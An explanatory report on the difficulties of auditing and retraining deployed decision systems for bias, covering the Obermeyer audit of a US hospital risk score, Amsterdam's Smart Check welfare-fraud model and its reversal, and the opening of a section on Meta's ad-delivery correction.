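# Auditing and retraining AI systems already in use to correct bias: the difficulties, case by case

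## What auditing and retraining involve, shown on a hospital risk score

Hospitals, welfare offices, employers, police forces and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make decisions about people, or to guide the staff who make them. Some of these systems are biased, meaning that they systematically treat groups of people differently, or make mistakes about them at different rates, in ways that the system's purpose cannot justify. Correcting a biased system already in use requires detecting the difference, proving it, changing the system and checking that the change worked.

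An audit is a structured examination of a particular system against a stated standard, with documented findings. Retraining means fitting all or part of the system's model again, on different data or for a different goal. Both are harder with a system in use than in a laboratory, because the company that built the system usually keeps its workings private and a different organisation often holds the records that would reveal bias.

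A good first example is a risk score that American hospitals use to find patients who need extra care, because outsiders got an unusually full view of it. In October 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and three co-authors published an audit of the score in *Science*, titled *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, traced the gap to a single design decision, and then worked with the company that made the score on a repair.

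### The system and the people around it

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex illnesses. These programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive and places are scarce, so hospitals buy software to identify the patients who would benefit most. The product in this case was Impact Pro, from Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

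A deployed system includes the model, its data and settings, and the staff and procedures around it, and bias can enter at any of these parts. The training data are the past examples from which the developer fits the model. Here they were one year of insurance claims, which included each patient's age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, here the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The model turns a new patient's claims into a score. A threshold is a score above which something happens, and the hospital in the audit had two. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. For patients above the 55th, the hospital showed the primary care doctor, who is the system's human user, some background from the records and asked whether the patient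 would benefit.

Optum was the provider, the company that builds or sells the system. The hospital was the deployer, the organisation that uses it to make decisions. The researchers were the auditors, and regulators in New York later took an interest. The people affected were the patients, many of whom did not know the score existed. No single party had everything needed to correct the score. Optum had chosen the label and held the national training data. The hospital set the thresholds and held the medical records, which were the only way to check whether the score tracked illness.

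### Comparing patients with equal scores

The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 for all the hospital's primary care patients in risk-based contracts, which pass some of the financial risk of care to the hospital. These patients included 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. For each patient and year, the researchers had the risk score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, later costs, and a medical record with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure. Unlike most outsiders, they also knew which outcome the model predicted.

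An audit needs a standard, and theirs was a form of calibration: people with the same score should turn out, on average, to have the same need. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome of interest, the absence of bias between White ($W$) and Black ($B$) patients means

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B].$$

A system generally cannot meet every fairness standard at once, as Amsterdam found with its welfare-fraud model. The researchers chose calibration because hospitals use the score to rank patients by need, so a given score should indicate the same level of need for every patient.

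Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Counting conditions is a crude measure and depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so the researchers also compared laboratory values and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher, and other studies link that gap alone to a 30 per cent difference in mortality.

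### Why predicting cost understated need

The same equation gives a different result if $Y$ is cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995; in the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who tested it only against its own label, cost, would have passed it.

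Spending tracked illness differently in Black and White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. Across the whole sample, the average Black patient had 58 per cent more active illnesses than the average White patient but cost only 12 per cent more, and the average risk scores were almost level, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients. Cost was higher for the sicker group, which is why it looked like a reasonable stand-in for illness, but the difference was much too small. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health."

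Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Poorer patients face other obstacles to seeing a doctor, such as transport, work and child care, and Black patients are more often poor. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' perceptions or patients' distrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up considerably more preventive care. The audit cannot show how much each cause contributes to the gap, but the score could be repaired without knowing this.

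The hospital score used cost as a proxy for need, meaning a variable that carries information about it. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls this a measurement assumption, because developers replaced how much a patient would benefit, which nobody can observe, with cost, which every claims database records. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for organisations, calls the resulting error label choice bias, a mismatch between the ideal target of a system and the variable it actually predicts. It contrasts this with systems that aim at the right target but miss it for some groups. Its example is pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin and performed poorly in Black patients, probably because their makers had calibrated them mostly on White ones. More representative data can fix this second kind of error,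 but more claims data would only have made the hospital model better at predicting cost.

The playbook reports from experience that the wrong target is by far the more common fault. Automated checks do not catch it, because someone first has to decide what the system should predict. Other systems similarly use arrests as a measure of crime and income as a measure of creditworthiness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example in which the label is a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes. People who seldom see a doctor may have the disease without being diagnosed. A model trained on diagnoses therefore underestimated the risk for every group when compared with blood test results. The error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model's inputs included race and ethnicity.

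Optum's choice of label was still defensible. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the greatest savings. The choice was not unusual either. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues answer that care management does not lower all costs. It works mainly by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care. On that view, even a hospital that cared only about money should have predicted avoidable costs, from emergency visits and admissions, rather than total costs.

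A harder objection to every label in the debate is that hospitals want to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and these may not be the neediest patients, as using any of the labels assumes. Testing this assumption would require evidence of how the programme affects different kinds of patient, which neither a cost model nor a health model provides.

### Two results that commentators merge

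The most quoted figure from the audit, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation that involved no new model. The researchers took a White patient just above the 97th percentile, the cutoff for selection, and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps relied on patients' recorded health in the year that the score was meant to predict, which no hospital has when it makes its selection. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity and does not forecast what a retrained model would achieve.

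The researchers tested the effect of retraining in two ways. In the hospital's own data, they trained three new models the same way, without race, and changed only the label. They fitted each model on two thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. The table gives the results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
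|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The health model's patients accounted for less of total spending than the cost model's patients, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending. The 26.7 per cent is still far below 46.5, a share that none of the models in the paper reached.

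The other test used the provider's data. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the model's label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. This percentage measures the fall in excess illness at equal scores and does not directly measure any change in the racial make-up of the selected group.

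Later accounts nevertheless tend to merge the results. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, but that increase came from the swaps, not from a change of label. The summary that *Science* printed with the article contains a different error, the claim that reformulating the algorithm "eliminates" the bias. About a sixth of the measured excess remained.

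### Kinds of access and kinds of audit

Auditors have black-box access when they can send inputs to a system and read its outputs but cannot see the model or its data. With white-box access, they can examine the model, the training data and how the developer put them together. Grey-box access lies in between and may include documentation, logs or tests under the provider's control. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) say that a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have either grey-box or white-box access, and outside researchers, civil society and users have black-box access.

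The hospital audit does not fit the scheme. The auditors were outsiders who had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, but the deployer gave them the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it was trained to predict and, most importantly, data on patients' later health.

An auditor with only black-box access would probably have missed the bias. The classic black-box method is the correspondence experiment, in which researchers submit cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) recounts an early one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers the same job applications under names such as Lakisha or Emily. Applications with names that suggested a Black applicant received significantly fewer callbacks. An auditor could have tried this on the hospital score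 with pairs of invented patients who differed only in race. Both patients in each pair would have received the same score because the model did not use race, and the auditor might have concluded that the score was unbiased.

The audit needed outcome data, and with such data an auditor can do a good deal without seeing the model. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) proposed that developers state exactly what their product predicts and that others test those predictions in an independent dataset, overall and for protected groups. Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets. Obermeyer conceded that getting the data is "a non-trivial problem", and disclosed that a company he co-founded offers a free service of this type. The test would reveal if a score misjudges a group, but someone who can retrain the score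 would still have to repair it.

Audits also differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine its system. In a commissioned audit, the organisation hires outsiders, and in an independent audit, the auditors have no contract with it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, instead count hired auditors as internal because the company they examine often selects and pays them. Independent auditors choose their own targets, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation from the company. Under either classification, an audit must be separate from the engineering, and Birhane and colleagues would accept a company's employees as auditors only if they, or at least the audit process, are separate from the work of building the system. Optum's rerun of the hospital analysis on its national data was valuable confirmation, but whether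 it was an audit in this sense depends on who inside the company ran it, which is unclear from the published accounts.

An audit of any type can also start too late, after the system's objective has been set. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors who take the objective as given may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the goal. Asking those questions about the hospital score would have led auditors straight to the label.

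### The possible corrections, from shallow to deep

Once an audit has established a bias, the organisations involved have three options, from the least to the most extensive: change only what happens to a finished score, change the model and its training, or stop using the system.

| Correction | Who can make it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Move a threshold | Usually the deployer | Control of the setting, and capacity to deal with the people newly flagged |
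| Add a filter or an instruction | Deployer or provider | A rule that catches the errors, and tests for side effects |
| Fine-tune the model | Provider, or a deployer with access to the model | A smaller set of suitable examples for further training |
| Reweight the data or change the label, and retrain | Usually only the provider | The training data, the training process, and a better label or a sound account of how the old one errs |
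| Replace the system | Deployer | Money, a way out of the contract, and an alternative without the same fault |
| Withdraw the system | Deployer or provider, sometimes under orders from a regulator | Another way to make the decisions |

Changing the threshold would have done little to reduce the disparity. Lowering the cut-off from the 97th percentile to the 90th would have brought in more patients of both races, but the disparity would have remained, because the swapping procedure raised the Black share at every threshold above the median. Separate thresholds for Black and White patients could have closed the gap, but the hospital would then have had to ration care explicitly by race, which invites legal and political trouble.

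A filter is a rule that acts on a model's inputs or outputs. With a chat model, the equivalent is often a standing instruction in plain language. A filter could have increased the share of Black patients in the hospital's programme. In one simulation, the researchers kept the number of patients enrolled at each level of the score the same but chose those with the most predicted chronic conditions. The resulting group was 26.9 per cent Black, against 19.2 per cent in the programme's actual enrolment. A hospital could do this with its own records and without the provider's permission, although it would have to build and maintain a second model.

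Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. It matters most for large language models, which are very expensive to train from scratch. It offers little for a score built from insurance claims, since a research team could fit three alternative scores from scratch for a single paper.

Retraining on a better label addressed the source of the bias in the hospital case, and it was possible because the records already contained diagnoses and test results. An employer, by contrast, observes the performance only of the people it hired. Where nobody can obtain a better label, developers sometimes reweight the data, which means giving some examples more influence than others to offset the bias. Isley and colleagues object that such methods rest on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels.

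Their own experiment shows how readily a model picks up bias from labels even if nobody tells it which group a person belongs to. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. Then they corrupted the scores on purpose, adding $b$ points on average for men and subtracting $b$ points for women, and trained a model on the text of the applications with the gender field left out. To measure the model's bias they compared its predictions for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. Their analysis gives

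$$\text{bias} = \text{baseline bias} + 2b \times d,$$

where the baseline is the bias of a model that learned from the uncorrupted scores, and $d$ is the average difference between the two versions in the probability that the applicant is male, judging from the text. They estimated $d$ at 0.91. If $b$ is one point, the artificial gap is two points, and about 1.8 of them pass into the model. Since the researchers injected the bias themselves, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism and says nothing about how much bias real admissions data contain.

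It also suggests giving the model less information as a remedy when a bad label can't be replaced. Isley and colleagues replaced the raw text with scores on criteria that experts had written down, such as coursework and work experience. The resulting models reduced the disparities between groups and selected stronger cohorts. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) similarly reports that, in the hospital case, leaving out some predictors could make a cost model both fairer and more accurate about health. Simple and complex models were trained to predict cost, then tested on whether they identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year.

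Organisations under pressure may never retrain their systems. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a live system has to be corrected fast, which they argue rules out full retraining and calls for quicker updates. This favours the options at the top of the table, although the fix for a wrong label is further down.

A hospital can replace or withdraw a system without the provider's cooperation, but neither step guarantees an improvement. A hospital that replaced Impact Pro with a rival product in 2019 would quite likely have bought another cost predictor. One that stopped using scores would have relied on its doctors' judgement. The economist Katherine Baicker warned that doctors' judgement has its own biases at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 (printed as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). The playbook advises trying a better label first, then considering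 collecting new data, and suspending or abandoning the system if neither works.

### What became of the product

In public, the provider was less accommodating than its engineers had been in their work with the researchers. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group's chief executive, calling on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied, as the Star Tribune reported, that the researchers had found the cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, but the researchers objected to its being designed to predict cost.

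Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The company argued that the cost model was only one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The audit contains a test of this. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each level of the score, at the rates it actually used, 18.3 per cent of them would have been Black. With doctors deciding, the figure was 19.2 per cent. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 per cent. In this hospital, at least, the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

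Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker followed up by asking two federal agencies and health company executives about biased algorithms and the safeguards against them, as Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*. The researchers had said in 2019 that they hoped to see the improvements in a future round of the product's development.

More than four years later, in February 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical teams and that together they had rebuilt the algorithm to be much less biased. But it was "not totally clear" to him whether the company was now selling the rebuilt version or the original. He said that none of the companies with cost-predicting tools had publicly disavowed them, and he believed that such tools were still in use. Wyden suggested that 100 million patients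 were still suffering discrimination. In reply, Obermeyer confirmed only that the tools were still in use. His own estimate of 150 million people a year counted everyone whose care such scores influenced in 2019, not just those who were disadvantaged.

Neither Optum nor any outside auditor appears to have published measurements of the product in use since the original audit. The 84 per cent reduction comes from a trial on stored data, before any release. Finding out whether patients got the benefit would require repeating the 2019 comparison on current scores and medical records, which any hospital that buys the product already has.

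## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: retrained for fairness, then tried on real applicants

Amsterdam tested a retrained model on new people, which was not done in the hospital case. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), which picked out welfare applications for investigation. Staff found that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants, and they retrained it until most of that gap was gone. In 2023 they used it to screen real applicants. This time it wrongly flagged migrants less often than other applicants, and the city dropped the model.

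The public details come from a joint investigation by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of the magazine's article, covers the history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics. The city gave the reporters its code, its documentation and several versions of the model. Data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

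### What the model was for

Amsterdam caseworkers read each application for welfare and send suspicious ones to an investigations department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told reporters that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". The city meant Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, reduce the number of investigations and make a larger share of them justified. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

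The model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each characteristic separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third decided on the benefit.

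The training data were 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". The city conceded that its staff had applied this label subjectively, so it could be biased, as the cost label was in the hospital score.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results arrived in May 2022. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

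Unusually, the city measured its caseworkers in the same way. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, nobody could have known whether the model would improve the existing process or make it worse, as this first version did for migrants.

### Four measures of the same model

"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first model, and who was worse off depended on the measure.

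| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | What share of the group's flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of those who should not be flagged does the model flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

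Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken. The figures also imply that city staff judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these data, and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch, to be worth investigating. That difference could reflect the applications, the staff's own bias or both.

This conflict was already well known from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer, Northpointe, answered that it met the standard of calibration, which Obermeyer's team later applied to the hospital score. Vadlamani and colleagues report that, when checked with an auditing tool called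 AVOIR, each side's claim holds under its own definition of fairness.

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many true cases they contain, and a model is equally good for both in two respects. In each group, it flags 60 per cent of the true cases, and 60 per cent of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
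| True cases flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |
| False positive share | 200/1,000 = 20% | 120/1,000 = 12% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an innocent member of group B, although a flag means the same thing in both groups. In general, if $p$ is the share of true cases in a group, $t$ the share of true cases that the model flags and $v$ the share of flags that are correct, then

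$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t.$$

If $p$ differs between groups but $t$ and $v$ do not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never finds a true case.

Equalising one of the other measures can make the model miss more true cases in one group. Suppose a city wanted the same false positive share in both groups, and made the model stricter with group A until it wrongly flagged only 120 of its members. If 60 per cent of the flags were still correct, the model would find 180 of the group's 500 true cases, or 36 per cent, while still finding 60 per cent in group B. The false positive rates would be closer, at 24 per cent in group A and 17 per cent in group B, but not equal.

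Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it reasoned that unjustified investigations do harm and that every group should bear the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate. An auditor needs only the size of each group and the investigation results for the people flagged, while the false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applications were sound, and normally nobody investigates those.

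Because the false positive share counts the whole group, including people whose applications did need checking, it can understate the risk to everyone else. In the first model, non-Dutch applicants had a false positive share about 30 per cent higher than Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate about 70 per cent higher.

When groups differ in their share of true cases, an imperfect model cannot be equal across groups on every measure, but a more accurate one can still narrow several gaps at once. If the city's labels are assumed to be correct, a perfect model would have eliminated the gaps in false positives and false discoveries and cut the gap in selection rates from 18 percentage points to 13. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

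### Reweighting, step by step

The team expected the city to cancel the project if they could not remove the bias against migrants. They turned to reweighting the past cases. The example below uses the standard formula and invented numbers.

In a set of 1,000 past investigations, 600 involve people with a Western nationality and 400 involve people with a non-Western one. Investigators judged 270 of the first group (45 per cent) and 240 of the second (60 per cent) worth investigating, or 51 per cent overall. If this label were unrelated to nationality, the figure would be 51 per cent in both groups. The weight for each combination of nationality and label is the number of cases expected at that rate divided by the actual number.

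| Kind of case | Actual | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 306 | 1.13 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 294 | 0.89 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 204 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 196 | 1.23 |

The model is then trained again to find the settings that give the smallest total error over the past cases, with each case's error multiplied by its weight. A wrong flag on a non-Western applicant now adds 1.23 to the total instead of 1, and a missed true case in the same group adds 0.85. Characteristics that predicted the label mainly because they went along with nationality now do less to reduce the total error, so the model relies on them less. Amsterdam adjusted the weights in the same direction for each of the four groups. It needed applicants' nationality to calculate the weights, even though nationality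 was not one of the model's 15 characteristics.

In the city's tests, the method gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, stating that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

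The correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also worsened the disparity for full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model balanced for migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

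The city had also had an earlier warning in October 2020, when a researcher named Goedhart completed a study at the City of Amsterdam comparing fairness algorithms. According to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, by the Dutch statistics office CBS, she concluded that such formulas "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the initial data.

### The pilot and the reversal

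The city ran the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test and in the same direction as the caseworkers' own biases. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations rose, although the aim had been to reduce it, and that the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed.

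The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It says the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no results from the same period to compare it with, though the magazine's article says a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model beat the old method relies on a comparison with a different period, and deserves less confidence than the finding that the model sent too many people to be investigated.

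Neither account reports that the city had shown the model to be fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

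### Why the balance did not last

Nobody has established the cause of the reversal. There are at least three plausible explanations, and they may have worked together.

The training data covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half of them were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. If caseworkers referred Dutch applicants on slight suspicion but others only on strong evidence, the non-Dutch people in the training data would include an unusually high share of cases worth investigating. Reweighting would then correct for a difference that selection had partly created, and would overcorrect among ordinary applicants, at the expense of Dutch applicants. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the reversal and the city's finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often.

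The applicants may also have changed, as more than a year passed between the last applications in the first test and the pilot. The weights depend on how nationality, the 15 characteristics and the label were related in the old cases. Suppose that having lived at many addresses was once a sign of a non-Western nationality, so the retrained model gave it little importance. If such a history later became common among other applicants, the model would be lenient toward them instead.

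The third possibility is that the numbers were small enough for chance to explain the gap. Suppose the pilot had equal numbers of male and female applicants and wrongly flagged 200 people. A gap of 22 per cent would mean it wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. Results for smaller groups, such as migrant women with children, would be even less certain. The same doubt applies to the good results before the pilot, because a correction that balances one set of cases may partly fit chance patterns in that set.

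The rise in investigations is easier to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will overestimate the share of positives among ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold for flagging applicants was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but might not have corrected the reversal.

### Objections that better results would not have answered

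In the autumn of 2021, the city had put the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, before the first bias results, the council advised the city to stop.

Besides questioning the model's accuracy, the council said that treating year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It thought processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on with the project, but the council stopped taking part.

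Removing variables answered at most the first objection. A model with identical error rates for every group would still have scored every applicant to find a small minority. The city argued that better screening would spare people needless investigations. That is a fair reply on proportionality if the screening is better, but the pilot did not show that it was. On democratic control, city council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

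More safeguards might not have persuaded benefit recipients to accept Smart Check either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Their distrust had recent causes. In the national childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm to help select families, and the government resigned in 2021. Rotterdam began using a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the consultancy Accenture helped to build the model, and its 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations and paused it in 2021 after criticism from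 outside auditors, according to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Reporters later rebuilt the system and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam used far fewer inputs, left out the most sensitive ones and tested for bias repeatedly, so its failure matters more to the debate over whether such models can be fair at all.

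### Two readings of the outcome

De Zwart and the Participation Council believe the pilot confirmed that the city should never have built the model. De Zwart says Amsterdam used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He thinks nobody can legitimately use records of past behaviour to judge what a particular person will do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Bodaar, who had worked on the project, came to think it was perhaps too early to use AI for this purpose, and said the city would not do it again.

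On the other reading, the testing worked. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to correct it, tested the retrained model on a limited number of people, and stopped before full use. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, argues that any solution will take trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

The evidence is not enough to support the first reading. A few months' trial of one model, with one correction for one characteristic, cannot show that no such model could be fair, and the conflict between fairness measures shows only that somebody has to choose among them. De Zwart's deeper objection does not depend on how the pilot turned out.

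The second reading is closer to what happened, but it gives the city too much credit. The tests before the pilot produced reassuring results that did not hold up, and the city published them in the register. The pilot revealed the problem, but it also subjected applicants to unjustified investigations. Amsterdam could have run the retrained model on new applications without acting on its flags, as it had done with the first version. Investigators would have had to check a sample of applications, including some the model did not flag, but they would have had a good chance of seeing the reversal before it affected anyone.

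The city also stopped because it could not rule out discrimination with certainty, a standard its caseworkers could not have met either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the decision "a bit like no decision", since it returned applicants to a process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors treat fairness as a limit and continuously estimate the risk that a system has crossed it. That would at least have let the city ask whether the model or the caseworkers were more likely to be over the limit, and by how much.

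Groot Wassink's department at the City of Amsterdam told the council in a 2024 letter, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that it could not prevent bias altogether because every person has some. It planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see how much bias affects enforcement. Random checks would also provide results for people nobody had suspected, which the 3,400 training cases lacked. Amsterdam had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

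## Meta's advertising system: correcting a live system without records of race

Amsterdam could reweight its old cases because it knew each applicant's nationality. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, keeps no record of its users' race, yet in January 2023 it began correcting the racial make-up of the audiences for housing ads in the United States. It added a second system rather than retraining the models that decide who sees an ad. The new system estimates the racial make-up of each ad's audience so far and changes the ad's bids while it is running.

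### How an untargeted ad gets a skewed audience

An advertiser on Facebook describes an audience, such as adults living near a certain city, and sets a budget. Whenever one of those people is about to see an advertising slot, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

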